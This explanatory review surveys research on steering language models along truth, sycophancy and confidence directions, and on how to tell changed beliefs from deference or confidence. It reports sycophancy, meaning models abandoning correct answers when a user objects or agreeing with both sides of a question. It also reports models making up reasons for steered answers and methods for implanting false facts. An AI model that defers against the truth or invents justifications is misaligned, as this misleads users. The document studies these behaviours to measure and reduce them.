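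The vector still affected more than the choice of one word. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after its answer 74 percent of the time. Steering toward "true" raised this to 99 percent. Steering toward "false" reduced it to 0.2 percent, and the model went on to add information such as where the person was born.

Yang and Jia then added the word "is" after every answer, so that the model couldn't stop there. Llama now withdrew 57 percent of its wrong answers without steering, 97 percent when steered toward "false" and 32 percent when steered toward "true".

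They also looked at how the edit affected the later text. Attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token, and value vectors carry that information. Copying only the most changed weights from a steered run into an unsteered one raised the 57 percent to 59. Copying the value vectors at the last token of the answer raised it to 98. Most of the effect therefore came from a change in the information available from that token, which is evidence that later computation uses the edited activation.

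### Doubt about the answer, or a changed fact

A model might retract its answer because its belief about where Hillary Clinton was born has changed, or because it has come to doubt the answer while its knowledge of her birthplace stays the same. The steered models' replies fit doubt better. When Yang and Jia asked for a poet born in Panama City, the steered Llama withdrew its answer, Giannina Braschi, and correctly added that she was born in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The edit appears to have made the model check its answer against a stored fact, which was still intact.

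The correct answers that steered models retracted would be more informative. A model that now believes something different should name a different birthplace and keep to it in later questions, whereas one that only doubts its answer might retract it and then give the birthplace that shows it was right. The retraction rates don't distinguish these cases.

Yang and Jia argue that their direction does not represent uncertainty. They tried to predict retractions from three measures of uncertainty, including how spread out the model's word probabilities were and how often it gave the same answer when asked again. All three did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.53.

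But these measures come from the model's outputs, and its internal uncertainty may not show there. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies when three 32-billion-parameter models accept an answer and when they backtrack, or go back over it. Here too, the spread of word probabilities had no significant relation to what the model did next. Yet a direction fitted only on the models' stated confidence, from 0 to 9, changed the probability of a word like "Wait" after an answer about as much as a direction fitted on backtracking itself.

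A small edit to an activation can change what a model writes next. *VERS* (2026) describes a method that translates an activation into a written explanation, lets the experimenter edit the explanation, and converts the difference between the two versions back into a vector. On reasoning that led to correct answers, one edit that expressed doubt without changing any fact in the problem raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8 to 35.1 percent. With a random vector of the same length, the share was 6.5 percent.

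Yang and Jia's test on school mathematics problems also suggests that some of the benefit comes from interrupting the model. They steered Llama around the first wrong token on 188 problems it had got wrong. Steering toward "false" corrected 38 percent of them, but steering toward "true", which should have reinforced the mistake, also corrected 18 percent. Only the difference of about 20 percentage points can be attributed to the direction of steering.

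Doubt about the earlier answer therefore explains the retraction results at least as well as a changed belief about the fact does, and it needs fewer assumptions. It also explains the extra information, since doubt about an answer is a reason to check it. The effect still goes beyond a preference for the word "false", because the vector changed how the model treated its own earlier answer, and this affected several sentences of later text.

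### What a test on a named fact would need

No experiment described here edits a named fact with a truth vector and then tests the model on what the edit implies. Such a test could add the vector at the end of the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." The follow-up questions should include some whose answers would change from no to yes if Chicago were in Canada, and some whose answers would change from yes to no. They should also include open questions, which don't offer an answer to agree with, and control questions whose answers shouldn't change.

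| Question | No edit | Belief that Chicago is in Canada | General push toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do shops in Chicago price goods in Canadian dollars? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the drive from Detroit to Chicago end in another country? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the drive from Chicago to Toronto end in another country? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do people born in Chicago become US citizens at birth? | Yes | No | Yes |
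| What currency should a visitor to Chicago bring? | US dollars | Canadian dollars | US dollars |
| Is Boston in Canada? | No | No | Yes |
| Is Chicago on Lake Michigan? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The experimenter can score the yes-or-no questions by the margin of "yes" over "no". If the vector raises this margin by u on questions whose answer should become yes, and by d on those whose answer should become no, then (u − d)/2 measures how far the answers follow the new fact and (u + d)/2 measures the general push toward "yes". With u = 3 and d = 2.8, these are 0.1 and 2.9. The vector would flip many answers to yes, but almost none of the effect would come from the model treating Chicago as a city in Canada.

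The comparison run should contain the same false sentence without the vector. Experimenters should also check that the model can draw these conclusions. If it still recommends US dollars when told to suppose that Chicago is in Canada, the same answer under steering is weak evidence about the vector's effect. This check serves the same purpose as training a model on the puzzle before testing whether it uses an edited state.

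The experimenter should remove the vector before the questions begin and ask each one in a separate run. Otherwise one answer could influence the next, and the model might stay consistent with its earlier answers without using the edited fact. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) illustrate the risk in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They fitted a direction to predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would answer yes or no, and steered along it while the model reasoned. In one case, the model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer that steering had pushed it toward. In other cases, it wrote correct premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

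A steered model that writes "Chicago is in Ontario, so the answer is yes" may therefore be making up a reason for its answer. Cox and colleagues also steered at the tokens where the model gave its final answer, so part of the effect could come from pushing the answer directly. If the vector is removed before the model is asked about currency and citizenship, the model has no steered answer to justify, so it is harder for it to pass those questions by making up a reason.

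Research on editing a model's weights offers ways to check the intermediate steps. To get from Chicago to the currency, the model has to go through the country, so "Canada" should become more prominent inside the model before the answer appears. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that, with a weight-editing method, the new intermediate answer on two-step questions rose from a median rank of 1,072 among the model's candidate words to 34 at the final layer. *ACE* (2025) instead blocks the part of the edit that acts at the last step. If the intermediate activations survive and only the final answer weakens, the new fact was used in the earlier steps, not only inserted at the end.

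Even a model that passes this test might hold the new fact only superficially. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares ways of implanting false facts in models and tests whether the facts carry over to related questions, survive scrutiny and resemble genuine beliefs in the model's activations. Training on synthetic documents that treat the fact as true did well on all three. Prompting and direct edits to a model's internal mechanisms produced shallower changes, which often failed under scrutiny. Adding a truth vector at the end of one sentence changes much less than any of these methods, so the test should also include a follow-up that challenges the steered model, such as asking whether it is sure that Chicago isn't in Illinois.

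## Separating truth from agreement and confidence

Asking a steered model whether it is sure also signals that the speaker doubts its answer. The model may defer to the speaker without changing its belief about where Chicago is, or it may repeat its answer with more or less confidence. A truth vector could affect both deference and confidence, and an experimenter could mistake either effect for a changed belief.

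### Agreeing whatever the question

Survey researchers have long known about acquiescence, which Jon Krosnick defined as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". Daniel Braun uses this definition in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Krosnick put the size of the effect at around 10 percent. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, that people first accept a statement to understand it and need a second, more effortful step to reject it. On this account, respondents who lack the motivation for the second step agree.

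Questionnaire designers use balanced keying to reduce the effect of people's habit of agreeing. They word half of the items so that agreeing indicates more of a trait and the other half so that it indicates less. Someone who agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" probably has a habit of agreeing. *Measuring single constructs by single items* warns that balancing can't be expected to remove the problem completely, partly because reversed items often contain a negation. The same caution applies to language models because some of them judge negated statements badly.

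Braun gave five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. Other prompts asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. In English, the plain yes-or-no question produced 31 to 203 percent more answers equivalent to the second option than the neutral prompt did. Braun concluded that the models, unlike people, lean toward the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

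The published counts for English support a different reading. A "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, the first option, but Braun compares the number of those answers with how often the model picked the second option. Balanced keying gives a better comparison, because a model whose judgment doesn't depend on the wording should say "no" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions, or half the time across the pair.

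| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | "No" across the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

Four of the five models said "yes" more often than "no" across the two wordings, as an acquiescent person would. This doesn't prove acquiescence, because a model that barely distinguished "agree" from "disagree" could also give unbalanced answers. Before steering one of these models, an experimenter should use both wordings to measure how much it already leans toward "yes" or "no".

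### Opinions from both sides

Acquiescence doesn't depend on who is asking, but sycophancy depends on what the speaker thinks. Testing for it therefore means changing the speaker's opinion.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Matthew Buchan presented 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from both sides, making 50 items. For example, the user thinks cats are better than dogs in one item and that dogs are better than cats in another. The prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation and asked for YES or NO, followed by an explanation. Buchan collected 20 replies per item.

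Testing only one side would have been misleading, because on seven topics the model agreed with both sides, 93 percent of the time on average. It seems to have a stable preference for books over movies, since it agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better and disagreed at a similar rate with the opposite view. On six matters of clear fact, such as the shape of the Earth, it mostly accepted the true side and almost never the false one.

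Buchan then made a vector to reduce sycophancy by subtracting the average activation before agreeing replies from the average before disagreeing ones, at layer 8 of 32. Steering with it reduced agreement by 89 percent on the sycophantic topics and by 14 percent on true facts, from starting rates of 93 and 96 percent. The steered model was less willing to affirm that the Earth is round, but the vector affected its opinions about cats and dogs much more. With a random vector, the gap between the two groups was about 7 points instead of 75. The vector didn't act only on sycophancy, because agreement with true facts also fell. Nor did it simply push toward "no", which should have reduced agreement about equally in both groups, since they started at similar rates.

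Buchan concludes that the vector carries a general disagreement signal that affects some kinds of agreement more than others. However, a ceiling effect may hide part of the push on true facts. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93 to about 10 percent, a change of nearly 5 in log odds. If the model affirms that the Earth is round with probability 0.999, the same change would leave it agreeing almost 90 percent of the time. Twenty replies are too few to distinguish 0.999 from 0.97, so a uniform push toward "no" could account for a good part of the difference between sycophantic topics and true facts.

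The vector's effect also depended on the prompt. When Buchan dropped the instruction to be a friend and asked the same questions neutrally, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5 percent. Under this neutral prompt, the vector at half the earlier strength cut agreement with true facts from 100 to 70 percent, compared with a cut of only 3 percent under the friendly prompt. A vector that barely affects factual answers under one prompt may therefore damage them under another.

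To see whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, Buchan compared the main directions along which activations vary within each group. The overlap between the two sets of directions was 0.15 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), compared with about 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. The two kinds of agreement therefore lie in largely separate subspaces. But the vector's projections onto the two subspaces were almost the same size, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so this geometry doesn't explain why the vector affected one kind so much more.

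Differences in subject matter may explain some of the separation. The sycophantic items were mostly about taste and the factual ones about things like vaccines and the moon landing, whereas each half of a random split contains both kinds of topic.

### Agreement and correctness as two parts of an activation

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims on the same subject matter. In their data, a user gives a wrong answer, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", or the right one, and the model either echoes it or doesn't. For each kind of agreement, they fitted a difference-in-means direction between those replies and all others. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical from layer 2 to layer 10, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.07.

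A simple sum shows what this could mean. Suppose an activation contains an agreement part **a**, which is positive when the model agrees with the user, and a correctness part **r** at right angles to it, which is positive when the model's answer is right. The direction for agreeing with true claims then points along **a** + **r**, and the one for agreeing with false claims along **a** − **r**, so

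cosine = (|a|² − |r|²) / (|a|² + |r|²)

**r** is about 7 percent as long as **a** when the cosine is 0.99, and about 93 percent as long when it is 0.07. On this account, the early layers mostly represent that the model is agreeing, and only later layers represent whether it is right to agree.

The same sum would explain Buchan's equal projections. A vector fitted on disagreeing and agreeing replies, with correct and incorrect answers equally common in both, has no correctness component. It points opposite to **a**, at the same angle to **a** + **r** as to **a** − **r**. Steering at a later layer wouldn't help, because the fit cancels **r** at every layer. In Buchan's tests, the vector was also unspecific at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24.

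Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered along the two directions, and each mainly changed its own kind of agreement. In Qwen3-30B, steering changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 17 points on average across layers and that of genuine agreement by 9, while the other kind changed by about one point or less. This is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because they kept only questions whose answers the model knew, so before steering it agreed with essentially every true claim and no false one. They then added the sycophantic vector and subtracted the genuine one, so a single agreement vector, added in one case and subtracted in the other, could have produced the same result. Marks and Tegmark's steering scores have the same weakness.

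A harder test used questions about common misconceptions. The unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation in half of its outputs, so steering could raise or lower the rate. The sycophantic vector changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and the genuine vector changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much.

### A truth vector when the user objects

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared a truth direction with a sycophancy direction in the same model. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then objected to the answers with phrases such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Without steering, Gemma abandoned 41 percent of its right answers and Llama 52 percent. They trained probes on single attention heads to distinguish replies that gave in to the objection from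 replies that didn't, and steered the heads with the most accurate probes away from giving in.

Steering Gemma along a "truthful" direction built with an earlier team's method raised the accuracy of both its first answer and its answer after the objection, but the model abandoned right answers just as often as before. Steering along the sycophancy direction made the model abandon fewer right answers and had little effect on the accuracy of its first answers. The probe weights for the two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and about a third of the 32 most predictive attention heads were the same for both.

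A vector that only made the models stubborn would reduce the abandoned answers too, but it would also stop the models from correcting their mistakes. The published accuracies are enough to work out both rates:

| Model | Right answers abandoned, no steering | Right answers abandoned, steered | Wrong answers corrected, no steering | Wrong answers corrected, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41% | 34% | 24% | 39% |
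| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 25% | 25% | 22% |

After an objection, Gemma corrected more of its errors with steering than without it, and Llama corrected about as many, so steering did not simply make either model stick to its answers. By contrast, the vector in Yang and Jia's retraction study made models withdraw right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Some of Llama's improvement may not be specific to sycophancy, because random vectors in the same heads also reduced the share of answers it abandoned, to 43 percent.

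Training may partly account for the separation between truth and deference in chat models. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of their five kinds of truth. On sycophantic answers, these probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Steering Llama-8B along a direction specific to sycophancy reduced its preference for correct answers to factual questions more than steering along the general truth direction did.

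The evidence that truth vectors leave deference alone comes from a few small models, so each new vector needs its own test. The experimenter can ask whether Chicago is in Canada after a user who thinks it is and after a user who thinks it isn't. If m₊ and m₋ are the margins in the two cases, then

V = (m₊ + m₋) / 2

S = (m₊ − m₋) / 2

V measures what the model favours regardless of who is speaking, and S measures how much the speaker's opinion shifts that. Suppose the unsteered margins are −2 and −4, which gives V = −3 and S = 1. A vector that adds 4 to both margins makes them +2 and 0. V rises to 1 and S doesn't change, so the vector has not made the model more deferential. A second vector that makes the margins +2 and −8 leaves V at −3 and raises S to 5. Both vectors make the model tell the first user that Chicago is in Canada, but only the second does so by increasing deference. A rise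 in V could still come from a readiness to affirm, which d′ and c would help to detect.

### Stated confidence and the probability of the answer

A vector that makes a model less confident can look like one that makes it more likely to agree. Jack Lindsey mentions this possibility in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. If the logit for "yes" is 4 below the logit for "no", the model says "yes" about 2 percent of the time. Lowering its confidence by halving every logit difference raises this to 12 percent, even though the model has no new preference for "yes". Questions whose usual answer is "yes" can separate the two explanations, because lower confidence makes "yes" less common there, while a greater tendency to agree makes it more common.

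Confidence can mean the probability a model assigns to its answer or the rating it gives when asked how sure it is, and the two can differ. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence before telling them that they could show the answer to a user or say "I don't know" instead. In four models without a reasoning stage, the answer's probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a labelled scale. But the ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13.

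The model might abstain whenever its confidence rating is low. The rating would then predict the decision well even if it were only a noisy estimate of being right. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the answer probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed whether the model later stood by its answer. A vector that raises stated confidence may therefore mostly make the model more willing to commit to an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

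Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model answered a question correctly, and another predicted how confident it said it was. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04. Steering Mistral-7B along the stated-confidence direction raised its average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 65 percent to 99 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 23 percent. In that test, the model only rated its confidence. When it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, stronger steering reduced accuracy more.

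A cosine near zero is only weak evidence that two directions are unrelated. Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between two truth probes explained 56 percent of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data. A cosine that gives little weight to directions with little variation in the activations explained 98 percent.

Confidence also affects how long a reasoning model keeps checking its work. Cheng and colleagues ran their three reasoning models on five benchmarks. In 84 to 89 percent of the runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it did so five to nine times on average. Steering toward higher confidence after one of these proposals shortened the remaining text by about 1,300 tokens, and steering toward lower confidence lengthened it by about 2,500. Since the answer rarely changes between proposals, much of the text that steering removes or adds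 is rechecking.

The researchers also applied a weak push toward confidence from the first token:

| Model | Change in length | Change in accuracy, five benchmarks | Accuracy on AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | 80.8% → 75.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | 71.7% → 70.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | 63.3% → 60.8% |

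The vector made the models stop sooner but did not help them solve more problems. On AIME, Olmo answered correctly in about 6 fewer of 120 runs. This could be chance, but it fits the idea that a model that is sure too early misses errors it would otherwise catch. When steering began only after 5,000 tokens, Olmo's average drop in accuracy shrank to 0.7 points.

### Telling louder from changed

Ying and colleagues' truth vectors for single kinds of truth mostly strengthened Llama-8B's preference for correct answers it already favoured. They did this by making the particular wrong name in the comparison less likely, while the probability of the correct name stayed the same.

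The wrong name in the experiment was the answer to a different question, and the model's own mistakes could be quite different. The experiment therefore doesn't fully test whether steering can correct those mistakes. It does show that the score can improve when the model has only become more confident in answers it already favoured.

This table shows invented margins of TRUE over FALSE for four statements, two of which the model gets wrong, under three kinds of steering. The sign of each margin gives the model's answer, and its size shows how confident the model is in it.

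| Statement | No steering | Confidence doubled | Push of 2 toward TRUE | Better judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, model right | +3 | +6 | +5 | +4 |
| True, model wrong | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| False, model right | −3 | −6 | −1 | −4 |
| False, model wrong | +1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Correct answers | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The average size of the margin rises in all three cases, from 2 to 4, 2.5 and 2.5, so a rise in confidence alone can't distinguish them. Doubling the confidence doesn't change the sign of any margin. The push toward TRUE corrects one wrong answer but strengthens the other, so the experimenter has to check the initially wrong answers separately for true and false statements. A new belief that Chicago is in Canada would turn right answers into wrong ones, but only on questions that depend on Chicago's country.

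Counting only corrected errors can also mislead, because changing a wrong answer to a two-option question always makes it right. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a vector flips one answer in five at random. On average, it corrects 60 wrong answers and makes 140 right answers wrong. The experimenter needs both counts, along with the same counts for a random vector that disturbs the model equally.

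*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) ran this kind of comparison with a vector for "unknown" instead of a truth vector. Three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters answered 4,000 questions about little-known and well-known facts, with "I don't know" allowed, and each gave one main answer and five sampled ones per question. The vector was the average activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct minus the average where at least one was. The control was a random vector matched to change the models' word predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

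The errors fall into three groups, based on the model's main answer and five additional samples. In an uncertain error, the main answer is wrong and reappears in at most two of the samples. In a confident error, the wrong answer reappears in at least four. In both of these groups, all six answers are wrong. In the third group, the main answer is wrong but at least one sample is right, so the model could produce a correct answer.

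| Model | Uncertain errors, rise in "I don't know" | Confident errors, rise in "I don't know" | Correct answer within reach, errors corrected | The same, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 points | +5 points | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 points | +4 points | 3% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 points | +2 points | 3% | 9% |

The vector changed many of the models' low-confidence answers but left most confident errors in place. It corrected no more errors than the random vector did, except in Llama, where the difference was about four questions out of 71. Sadeghi and Becker attribute these corrections to small pushes on answers that were nearly tied with the right one, rather than to the model retrieving the fact.
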